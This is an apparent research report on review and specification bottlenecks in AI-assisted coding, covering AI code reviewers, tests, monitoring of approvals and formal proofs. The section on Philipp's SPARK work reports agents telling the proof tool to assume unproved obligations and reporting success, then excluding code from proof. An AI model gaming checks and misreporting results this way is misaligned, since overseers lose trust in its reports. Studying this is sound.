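The simulated client was more helpful than most real ones. It had the complete requirements, and a supervising agent checked its answers before the coding agent saw them. People at the real shop might not have thought about discounted orders until the agent asks, and could then take a week to answer.

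The original conversations between clients and freelancers support the view that requirements emerge over time. When clients added requirements after the first request, on average 69% of the additions came in the first quarter of the conversation, and the other 31% came later, when the freelancer may already have been writing code. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a set of 75 tasks in which a simulated user gives new instructions as the work proceeds, starts from a similar finding in large studies of coding sessions, where most tasks began with incomplete requirements.

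### Time saved when models draft specifications

Models can also draft the specification. The most frequently repeated figure, a full day saved per feature, comes from a study of BMW's smartphone app. In that study, *Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models*, Fonseca, Lima and Faria (2025) built a system that reads a Jira ticket and the related code changes, then writes Gherkin scenarios, test scripts and "page objects", the code that tests use to operate a screen. On 13 real tickets, the system took an average of 259 seconds per ticket, and 56 of its 60 scenarios had the correct format.

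The saved day is weak evidence that specifications now take less work to write, though *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites it for that claim. The day is an estimate by some of the nine practitioners surveyed, whose comments were mostly about page objects and repetitive test maintenance. Nobody timed the same work by hand. The tickets already contained acceptance criteria, and developers had already written the code. One ticket asked for a link to BMW's Driver's Guide that would open the guide's app if the customer had it, open the App Store otherwise, and lead to the section on charging in the right language. People had made these decisions before the system turned them into tests.

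An experiment in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Use Case Model Generation from Software Requirements* (2025) comes closer to specification. Engineers who had a model's help took 60% less time on average to turn written requirements into use cases, which describe how people will use a system, and the quality was comparable to manual work. This task, too, begins after someone has written the requirements.

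Ferreira, Faria and Lima (2025), in *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models*, generated acceptance scenarios from short descriptions of what a user wants. Users found the scenarios helpful 95% of the time, and some scenarios revealed cases that people had overlooked. For the shop, a draft scenario that included an order in two parcels could be more useful than saving an hour of typing. It would improve the specification but could also lengthen the work, because someone would have to find out how the software should handle such orders.

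### How thin the evidence is

There is very little evidence that specification limits how much software firms finish. None of these studies gave some teams more capacity to specify and compared their output with other teams'. *The Specification as Quality Gate* calls specifications "the scarce resource", but it relies on a DORA report for the claim that the bottleneck has moved there. Sirqueira and Faciroli argue that the more capable models become, the more software depends on good specifications written by people. They support this mainly by reasoning from Brooks and from studies of related questions. Li and colleagues' results point partly the other way, since the strongest model also understood the requirements best after asking its own questions. People may therefore have to write down less as models improve, although they still have to know what they want.

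De Martino, Broccia and colleagues (2026) write in *From Prompting to Engineering* that it is still an open empirical question whether developers' effort shifts towards specification, and for which tasks. Their paper summarises a workshop whose group discussion had six participants.

Field trials are small. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month pilot of Spec Kit with 14 engineers in three teams, and presents it as an illustration, not a controlled experiment. In a larger test, with 128 runs on 32 features, Taghavi and Bhavani's *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) found that checking each step against the existing code raised quality by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, as judged by a language model. The test compared two versions of a spec-driven process, so it doesn't show whether specifying more carefully produces more software than prompting an agent directly.

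The interviews by Agarwal and colleagues offer some direct support. Several practitioners said that their time had moved from coding to planning, and one called implementation "the easiest part right now". But longer planning limits output only if other work has to wait for it. In *SWE-Clar*, incomplete requirements clearly caused failures, but the answers were free and immediate, so the results can't show how much work a firm loses while its developers wait for a decision.

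## Reviewing code by human reading

Once the refund page is in a pull request, someone at the online shop reads the code. The reviewer may notice a defect, such as counting the 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery. The reviewer may also point out that the checkout already contains a discount calculation, so the shop doesn't end up with two that disagree. After the review, a second person knows how refunds work, and the reviewer's approval allows the change to be merged into the main version.

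Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked 873 Microsoft programmers and testers why they did reviews. Finding defects was the main reason for 44%, and improving the code, for example its readability, for 39%. Only 8% put spreading knowledge first, though 16 of the 17 developers and testers interviewed mentioned it.

### How many faults reviewers find

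Reviewers' comments didn't match these priorities. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from Microsoft's review tool and found that only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to the code. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Six comments raised a high-level problem and five concerned security. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) gave similar figures for Microsoft. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand and change the code later.

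That paper's figures don't fully support its title. The share of comments about defects isn't a detection rate, as Entropic Thoughts objects in *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*. If a review has four comments and each has a 15% chance of concerning a defect, about 48% of reviews will mention at least one. Measuring how many defects reviewers miss would also require counting the ones that turn up later. Entropic Thoughts reports, from older software engineering books, that review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time.

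A firm therefore can't use the Microsoft figures to estimate how many more faults will reach customers if its reviewers read less carefully. The figures do suggest that much of the loss would be in maintainability. That damage takes time to appear, perhaps when a one-day change to the refund page takes a week. If a firm cuts back on review and outages don't increase in the next quarter, it hasn't shown that review was useless.

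Developers may already be learning less from code review. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, half said review had become less valuable for learning new ways of coding, and 28% disagreed.

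Of the same developers, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, and 56% said they now spent more effort checking that a pull request addressed the right problem. In addition, 44% said authors discussed designs with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. Some specification work therefore now happens during review, after the agent has written the code.

### Why reading doesn't speed up with writing

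According to research that Entropic Thoughts cites, a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of reviewing each day, if they read no more than about 50 lines per ten minutes, or 300 lines an hour. threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* describes a seemingly simple feature for which an agent produced 50,000 lines. Reading them at that pace would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. The pace comes from a time when people wrote the code, and a reviewer can skim repetitive parts faster, but even at five times that speed, the feature would take most of a working week.

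Most of a reviewer's time goes into understanding the change. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey at Microsoft, 91% of respondents said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, because they had to learn what the surrounding code was for. A developer who writes code by hand learns this context while writing it, but, as threedots.tech points out, a developer who receives code from an agent has to rebuild that context, and so does the reviewer. Reviewers at Microsoft often went to the author's desk to ask why a change was necessary, which helps less if the author hasn't read the code.

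Agents' code may also need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Adding reviewers helps more once they know the code. Czerwonka and colleagues found that programmers considered 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review. This is encouraging for a firm that wants to train more reviewers, but many of the comments concerned readability and style, which a newcomer can judge sooner than whether a refund will cause an error in the accounts.

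### The load on reviewers

Suppose a company has six reviewers who share 30 pull requests a day, and each pull request takes 30 minutes to read. That is 15 hours of reading a day, or 2.5 hours per reviewer. If pull requests double in size and reading time doubles with them, each reviewer needs five hours a day.

The example requires 12.5 hours of review a week before the doubling and 25 afterwards, and neither leaves much time for other work. Both figures are higher than what developers report. Czerwonka and colleagues cite research from 2013 in which developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and the median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey reported six to ten. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing, or less than three hours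 in a 40-hour week.

Doubling is a realistic assumption, at least for the size of changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that the average change landed by a person at Meta grew by 105.9% over one year, measured in significant lines of code. Developers also submitted 51% more changes per month, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as much code. With growth like Meta's, each of the six reviewers in the example would need to spend nearly eight hours a day on review.

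Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Adams and colleagues don't publish the share, so the decline could be slight or severe. Still, the company's records show more code and slower reviews, which fits the longer review times that Chen and Stratton measured across firms.

Reviewers can also respond to a heavier load by reading less closely. There are signs of this in the magazine LeadDev's survey, reported by Kerner, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck. In the survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, while 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said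 they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, benefits if people believe human reviewers can't cope. The survey also has no comparable answers from before coding agents, and reviewers didn't understand every detail then either.

### How many changes nobody reviewed

Estimates of how often agents' work goes without human review vary widely, even between studies that draw on the same data. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61.4%, reviews only by other agents for about 23%, and visible human participation for 15.9%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also uses AIDev, but only closed pull requests in repositories with at least 500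 stars, a measure of popularity on GitHub. Of those 11,048 pull requests, the researchers excluded 1,249 (11%) because no person had commented.

The low human share in the first study may have little to do with agents. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on human-written ones.

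Neither study gives the share of merged code that nobody read. Duma and colleagues included pull requests that were never merged, and they counted an approval without comment as no review, although the maintainer could have read every line. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) looks more closely at 54 pull requests that an automated account merged. A person had completed a review of 33 of them before the merge, and the other 21 had no recorded review, although a person may have set up the automatic merge in advance.

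Inside a company, a recorded approval can be harder to interpret than a missing one. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers where Manji is the technical lead. From October 3, 2026, every pull request needed approval from someone other than its author. Over the next two weeks, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main version, not counting routine updates by a bot, and all had a valid approval. But for 71 of them, or 27%, the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which.

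### Ways to reduce the load

The company with six reviewers can respond in several ways. The table starts from the five-hour day and applies some illustrative assumptions:

| Remedy | Assumption | Hours per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 pull requests, one hour each | 5 |
| Smaller changes | The same code in 60 pull requests, half an hour each | 5 |
| Authors check first | Authors remove a fifth of the code before submitting it | 4 |
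| Routing by risk | Half the pull requests skip human review, but they were the quick ones and took a quarter of the reading time | 3.75 |
| Limiting what comes in | 20 pull requests a day | 3.3 |
| Checking, routing and limiting together | All three assumptions above | 2 |

Smaller changes make each review better but don't necessarily reduce the total amount of review work. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments fell noticeably once a review covered 20 or more files. Small pull requests also let the shop release its refund form while the reviewer is still reviewing the discounts. According to Nijat's *Code Review Is Now the Bottleneck*, GitHub began a private test of "stacked" pull requests in April 2026. In a stack, each pull request builds on the one below it, so a large feature reaches the reviewer in parts.

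But changing one part of a stack can make approvals of the parts built on it out of date. Reviewers have to look again at any pull request that changes after they approve it. At Bashi AI, such changes cancelled approvals on a quarter of pull requests once the team began enforcing its review rule. Reviewers can also approve every part of a stack and still miss a problem that appears only when the parts run together.

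**Authors checking their own output** would shift work to the people who know what they asked for. Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey complained about authors who carelessly submitted AI-written code. They rated moving review work to authors and tools among the most helpful remedies, along with better organisational support, such as writing down knowledge that only a few people have. The researchers recommend that authors get an AI review before asking a colleague for one. Using AI for review wasn't associated with keeping up with reviews more easily, but teams with the longest queues may also be the keenest to try it.

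These are developers' opinions about what helps, and the study did not measure the time saved. The table also leaves out the time an author's check takes. The check saves effort overall only if the author finds problems faster than the reviewer would, or if it prevents a return that would make someone reread the whole change.

**Routing by risk** has the most data behind it. Meta's system, RADAR, decides which changes can skip human review. It first excludes certain areas, such as code subject to financial reporting law. A model called the Diff Risk Score then estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident, such as an outage. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 40% of the changes that cause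 incidents would still go unflagged.

Changes from approved automated sources with good safety records can skip human review if they score in the safest half. For code that people submit, the default cutoff is the safest 5%. Changes must also pass an AI review and automated checks. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Developers later undid RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and incidents were one fiftieth as common.

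Those comparisons don't show that RADAR reviews better than people, because it selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. A fair test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers as well. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. They also report that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck interprets this as 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%.

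RADAR was meant to free reviewers for risky changes, but the paper doesn't report whether those changes then got reviewed sooner or more carefully, which is the most important result for the question of bottlenecks. It leaves the effect on the backlog to future work.

A smaller company can route changes without a prediction model. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rights, database structure or interfaces shared between teams should go to an engineer who owns that area. Most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit skip human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and if someone submits risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews all their work until their record improves. threedots.tech often leaves the code for a page's appearance unread if the page looks right and works. The shop could do the same with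 the code that sets the refund button's colour, but someone should still read the code that sets the refund amount.

Someone has to define such rules. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. Rules based on a change's location in the code can also be wrong, for example if a change to a web page accidentally sends the customer's address to an advertiser.

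**Limiting incoming work** applies Goldratt's advice to slow the other steps to the pace of the constraint. The company might allow each developer two open pull requests. A developer who reaches the limit would help review a colleague's work before starting something new. If the reviewers can handle only 20 changes a day, the other ten would have waited anyway, so the limit doesn't reduce finished output, but somebody has to choose the 20 most useful changes. Kerner quotes Gill saying that product managers used to make such choices before anyone wrote the code, because engineers' time was expensive.

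Meta limits how many changes each of its automated tasks may produce, from 10 to 2,000 a day depending on the task. Adams and colleagues don't separate the effect of these limits from that of the rest of RADAR. A limit on the number of pull requests can backfire if developers respond by putting twice as much code into each one, so the company would have to watch their size as well.

### Detecting approval without reading

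A company that relies on human review should check that it happens. In the LeadDev survey, 24% of respondents said their organisation tracked no review metrics, and only 22% said it tracked defects that reached customers.

The simplest check compares the size of a change with the time before its approval. If someone approves 600 lines three minutes after the pull request opens, they have had time to read perhaps 15 lines at a careful pace of 300 lines an hour. A longer delay doesn't show that the reviewer read carefully, since someone who approves after two days may have spent only two minutes reading. threedots.tech gives an extreme example, a pull request called "stuff" that added almost 1.3 million lines and received a single comment, "lgtm" (looks good to me). Reading it at the same pace would take more than two working years.

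Long comments don't prove that someone read the code either. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. Together the pull requests changed 1,325 lines, which would take more than four hours to read. The engineer told Manji that AI agents draft such reviews and that the engineer checks their findings before posting them. Some of that checking may have happened before the ten minutes began, so the timing justifies asking questions but isn't evidence of negligence.

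The company should also make sure that reviewers approved the version it merged. Manji did this with GitHub's records:

1. Find the last commit in the pull request before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that commit, from an account other than the author's, given before the merge and not withdrawn.
3. Look for a successful run of the required tests on the same commit that finished before the merge.

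On October 14, an agent merged seven pull requests from one stack in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six went through with approvals for an earlier version and before their tests had started. This broke no company rule, because the code was still on working branches and the engineer approved the combined version before it reached the main branch. Someone who only counted approvals would not have noticed that six were outdated.

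All 263 merges into the main version passed this check, including the 71 that relied on an agent's approval. Manji had to search saved transcripts of the agents' sessions to find those 71, and Claude Code deletes these transcripts after about 30 days. If agents had their own accounts and couldn't use people's accounts, their approvals would be visible from the start.

None of these checks shows whether a review was any good. One of Bashi AI's engineers said they read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". But the same engineer ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, after it had passed in the automated run. Both engineers said that review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or unusual values. A reviewer who does this may catch more problems than a reviewer who reads every line.

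The shop could measure this directly by planting mistakes in pull requests, with its reviewers' agreement. Over a few months, someone would add a known mistake to 20 pull requests, such as counting the refund period from dispatch, and remove it before the merge if the reviewer missed it. If reviewers found 12 of the 20, their detection rate for such mistakes would be about 60%. The shop could repeat the exercise after the number of pull requests doubled to see whether reviewers still caught as many.

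## Checking code with AI reviewers, tests and proofs

If the shop's reviewer can't keep up, the shop can use AI reviewers, tests and formal proofs for part of the checking. Whether any of them shortens the queue depends on how much checking people still have to do.

### How an AI reviewer works

CodeRabbit is the most installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes what CodeRabbit does when a pull request arrives. It copies the repository and maps which parts of the code depend on which. It runs more than 25 conventional analysis programs, which search for known patterns of error, and gathers related issues, the team's settings and lessons from earlier feedback. A language model receives all this along with the changed code and writes comments on particular lines. At the shop, the dependency map could lead CodeRabbit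 to the discount calculation in the checkout, which a reviewer who saw only the new refund code would miss.

### What developers do with the comments

Lin and colleagues examined 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit that developers had answered, in 239 open-source projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of them, rejected 56.3% and passed the rest to colleagues for discussion. In 43% of the rejections, the reported fault didn't exist, so about a quarter of all answered comments were false alarms. In another 24% of the rejections, the developer had chosen the imperfect solution on purpose, for example in a prototype. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years.

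AI reviewers look much better in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which covers 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

The studies measure different things. Developers answered only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments, and disputed comments are probably overrepresented among those, because a developer who just fixes a fault has little reason to reply. Developers can mark a comment as resolved with one click, without changing the code, so a count of resolved comments can include some that had no effect. It also misses some useful comments. In a sample of 470 unresolved discussions, Cynthia and colleagues found 114 in which the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. Neither study gives the share of comments that improved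 the software.

A real repair may also be incomplete or temporary. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a reviewer who notices that a program accepts an order quantity of −3. The developer blocks negative numbers but forgets zero. A later change blocks zero, and a change to a shared function then allows it again. A comment marked as resolved after the first repair would stay marked as resolved throughout. Alenezi simulated the histories of 441 such concerns. Treating a concern as resolved once the commented lines had changed gave the wrong answer in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in real projects, but it is a good reason to turn an important review comment into a test that runs after every change.

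AI reviewers may speed up decisions. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects. In two of their three project groups, reviews started by an AI agent or involving several agents reached a decision faster than reviews by people alone. Most forms of AI participation also came with more "review smells", warning signs of a poor review process.

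Both results are weaker than they sound. The researchers measured review time per thousand lines of code, which makes reviews of large changes look quick, and agents took part in those reviews more often. One of the warning signs, that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests, is bound to appear when a team runs the same AI reviewer on everything. The measures also don't include faults that reached users.

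### What AI reviewers miss

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 known faults in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then had nine AI systems review those pull requests. The best system found about a third of the faults. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments counted as useful. Asking developers whether an AI's comments are helpful therefore tells a team little about how many faults the AI misses.

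The strongest model in that test, GPT-5.2, is well behind today's models. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models from the same generation on 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. All 90 changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. At high effort, Opus accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones, at about 12 cents a review.

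If one in six incoming changes is wrong, as in the Django data that Shen and colleagues drew on, this reviewer lowers the share of wrong changes among those accepted from 16.7% to 8.8%. That is a large reduction for 12 cents, but about one in eleven accepted changes is still wrong. The true share may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Some of the apparent misses could therefore have been reasonable decisions.

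Neither team gave the same changes to human reviewers, so their results don't show that people would have caught more.

Results also depend heavily on the test. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) scores models from 0 to 1, penalising both missed faults and false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 on small examples with planted bugs and only 0.07 on real pull requests. But the test on real pull requests used a crude method, which treated the places changed by a bug fix as the locations of the bugs. On another set of real pull requests, where people had identified the problems, the same model scored 0.36. Reviewing real changes is harder, but the gap is probably much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

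AI reviewers do worst where the relevant knowledge isn't in the repository. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on the instruction files that teams write for coding agents. The reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised. They did somewhat better at spotting outdated statements, which they could check against the code. For ordinary code, the detection rates the paper cites from other benchmarks range from 20% to 77%. Because that range is so wide, the shop would learn more by testing its AI reviewer on the same planted mistakes it uses to test its people.

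### When author and reviewer share blind spots

Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 80% of faults of every kind. Then 2% of all changes are faulty and slip through. Now suppose half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares with the author, so the reviewer misses them all. Those faults affect 5% of all changes. The reviewer catches 80% of the other half, which leaves another 1%, so 6% of all changes are faulty and slip through.

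Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps:

| Reviews | Faulty changes that slip through if reviewers are independent | If every reviewer shares half of the author's faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 2% | 6% |
| Two | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Three | 0.08% | 5.04% |

Models share some mistakes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research by Richter and Papadakis in which models misread an incompletely described task in the same way. The shop's one-sentence refund rule is similarly incomplete. If an agent assumes that the 30 days start at dispatch, a model reviewing its code may assume the same. Stronger models may not solve the problem. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites a study of more than 350 models in which the errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike.

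Song's own experiment tested whether a second review finds more errors when a different model does it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code and documentation, and Song added 150 errors to them. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, did about as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

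The reviewer's ability certainly matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote programs for 116 competition problems and another could correct them without running them:

| Author | Without review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

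GPT-5.5 improved its own programs considerably when it reviewed them, so a model can catch some mistakes in review that it missed while writing. But when it reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. A reviewer that only comments can't break programs this way, but its wrong comments still take up someone's time.

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) makes a broader argument about shared errors in three hypotheses. The first is that models of the same family repeat each other's mistakes, so a review without a specification compares the code only with itself. The second is that executable specifications, such as the shop's Gherkin scenarios, turn a problem whose answer becomes clear only in hindsight into one an expert can analyse beforehand. The third is that the faults such specifications can't catch are a clearly defined set, and that AI reviewers should concentrate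 on part of it, mainly structural problems such as a half-finished move to a new design.

The first hypothesis has the most evidence. Zietsman cites several studies in which models made similar errors, and reports three small experiments, each using five functions with one planted bug apiece. Claude found all the textbook mistakes, such as a loop that runs once too often, but did worse when the code broke a professional convention. In the last experiment, four AI tools reviewed a function that violated a rule about medical diagnosis codes, and all four missed the violation in all five attempts. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and piston aircraft. Claude approved it every time and gave the swapped values as the official rule, while Gemini found the mistake every time.

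These experiments show that a reviewer can't detect violations of a rule it has no information about. Because the bugs were planted, the experiments don't show that the reviewer repeats the author's mistakes. The scenarios caught every bug, but Zietsman had written them for exactly those bugs. A fairer test would also give the specification to the AI reviewer. Zietsman cites one industrial trial along these lines, in which developers adopted 90.9% more of the AI's suggestions when it worked from human-written specifications, but this figure doesn't measure how many faults the AI found.

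The second hypothesis rests on reasoning and was not tested separately. For the third, Zietsman proposes five categories of faults and calls the scheme untested. The CodeRabbit data offer it little support. About three quarters of the comments were about how the code functions and one quarter about how easily people can maintain it. Developers rejected 56% to 57% of both kinds. If AI reviewers were much better at judging structure, we would expect developers to accept a larger share of their comments about it.

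### What passing tests show

A passing test shows that the software gave the expected answer for one input. It doesn't show what happens with other inputs, whether the expected answer was right, or whether the next developer will understand the code. Among benchmark solutions by 39 coding agents, 14,446 passed the original tests, but Shen and colleagues found that 18.6% of those failed a stricter set. Stricter tests aren't always fairer, though, because some require details that nobody had asked for.

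*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) compared test results with the judgment of people who maintain the code. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how strict or inconsistent such decisions can be. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the problem.

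The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they couldn't revise their work after a maintainer's comments, as a human contributor could. Current agents would probably get a larger share of their code merged. But the study shows that a team can't replace review with tests and expect to accept the same code.

If an agent misreads a rule, such as a 30-day limit on refunds, the tests it writes for its own code can repeat the mistake. Even tests based on the right rule may check too little. A team can look for such gaps with mutation testing, which means deliberately inserting faults into the code to see whether the tests catch them. For example, if the team changes the limit from 30 days to 31 and every test still passes, no test checks that a refund is refused on day 31. Software can make thousands of these changes automatically, so the technique takes little of anyone's time.

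### From specification to proof

Formal verification removes the dependence on chosen inputs. For the shop's refunds, it would work as follows:

1. Someone writes a formal specification. One rule might be that, for every order and every combination of returned items, the total refund never exceeds what the customer paid.
2. A person or an agent writes the code. The first version takes 10% off each item's price and rounds to the nearest penny. It passes the shop's test with items for £20, £30 and £50.
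3. The author adds statements to the code that help to prove the rule, for example that after each item the total refunded so far is no more than the total paid for those items. A tool turns the rule and these statements into proof obligations, logical claims that must all hold.
4. A checker examines the proof step by step and accepts it only if every step follows.

In this case the proof fails. A customer who buys 20 items for £4.05 each owes £81, or £72.90 after the discount. That is £3.645 per item, which the program rounds up to £3.65, so a customer who returns all 20 gets £73 back. The test missed this because it used round prices. If the program always rounds refunds down, the rule holds for every order.

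A proof checker can be a small program that experts have examined closely. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the agent found it, so nobody has to trust the agent. Some tools rely instead on large automatic solvers, which their users also have to trust.

But the rule may be wrong or incomplete. A program that never refunds anything would satisfy it, and so would one that refunds either £45 or £40 in the disputed discount case, because both amounts are less than the customer paid.

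### What agents have proved so far

Formal verification used to take too much expert labour for most software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents using GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proofs. The software includes encryption methods, secure network connections and a messaging program. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed specifications but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. The proof tool confirmed 49,280 proof obligations, about a tenth of them from a component that a person had written.

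For a few encryption components, the proofs show that the code computes the right function. For most of the rest, including all the network software, they show only that certain errors, such as reading beyond the end of a list, can't occur while the program runs. In one component, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the fault appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with other software. In another, a method of encoding messages was correct only for the smallest setting. The proofs passed there too, and published test values exposed the mistake.

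Agents also tried to get around the checks. When one couldn't prove some obligations, it told the tool to assume they were true and reported success. After the supervisor forbade this, agents excluded parts of the code from the proof. Philipp couldn't ban all such exclusions, because some parts, such as the code that handles network connections, have to be left out.

One component needed about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had taken about six weeks to produce something similar. Philipp estimates that supervision takes 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand, but the estimate rests on a single comparison. Philipp concludes that the bottleneck moves to specifying software correctly and reviewing the specification against the published standard. This would be harder for the shop, because no standard exists for its refunds.

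Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the approach to existing programs. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use), in some cases after patching bugs. Anthropic notes that a proof for seL4, a kernel (the central part of an operating system), took 20 person-years.

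The new proofs cover narrower properties than the seL4 proof, which shows that the kernel does everything its specification demands. For a library used with RISC-V computer chips, they show that test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error if the program does one thing at a time and its input stays below a set size. That rules out a common route for attackers, but it doesn't show that the library gives the right results or that a larger input is safe. Still, the new proofs cover 123 libraries, far more than human experts could have covered in a similar time, and many firms could use such proofs without writing a specification for their own business rules.

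Having an agent verify its own code also takes more computing. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, cites a test on five software components in which it took up to 2.9 times as much computing as having the agent only write the code. The increase was much smaller for three of the five.

### Teams that ship unread code

Some people conclude that nobody should read code any more. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, and that human review of AI-written code delays delivery and gives "no genuine assurance". The queues that Chen and Stratton measured are consistent with the claim about delays. The claim that agents can serve every purpose of review is hard to reconcile with AI reviewers accepting nearly half of a set of wrong changes, unless something else catches the ones they accept.

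StrongDM, the company that published the Attractor specification, forbids people on its AI team to write or review code. Instead, the team writes scenarios that describe what a user wants to achieve, and hides them from the coding agents so that the agents can't write code just to pass them. The software is run through the scenarios using simulated copies of services such as Slack and Jira, and a model judges how often the result would satisfy the user. People still choose the scenarios and decide what counts as satisfactory.

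This arrangement addresses one weakness of tests that agents write for themselves, but the judge is still a model and may make the same errors of interpretation as the coding agents. StrongDM describes its methods in detail and has released software made this way, but its account doesn't include a fault rate that outsiders could compare with that of a team that reads its own code.

Hickey proposes replacing code review with proofs. People would read only the formal specification, perhaps 25 lines instead of 5,000 lines of code. Before they read it, automated checks would confirm that the proof contained no unproved assumptions and that the specification wasn't satisfied trivially, the way a program that refunds nothing satisfies the refund rule. Another check would insert faults into the code and confirm that the proof then failed. Hickey estimates that this would cut the human attention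 needed to review changes by more than 90%. No team has yet reported results from using the whole design.

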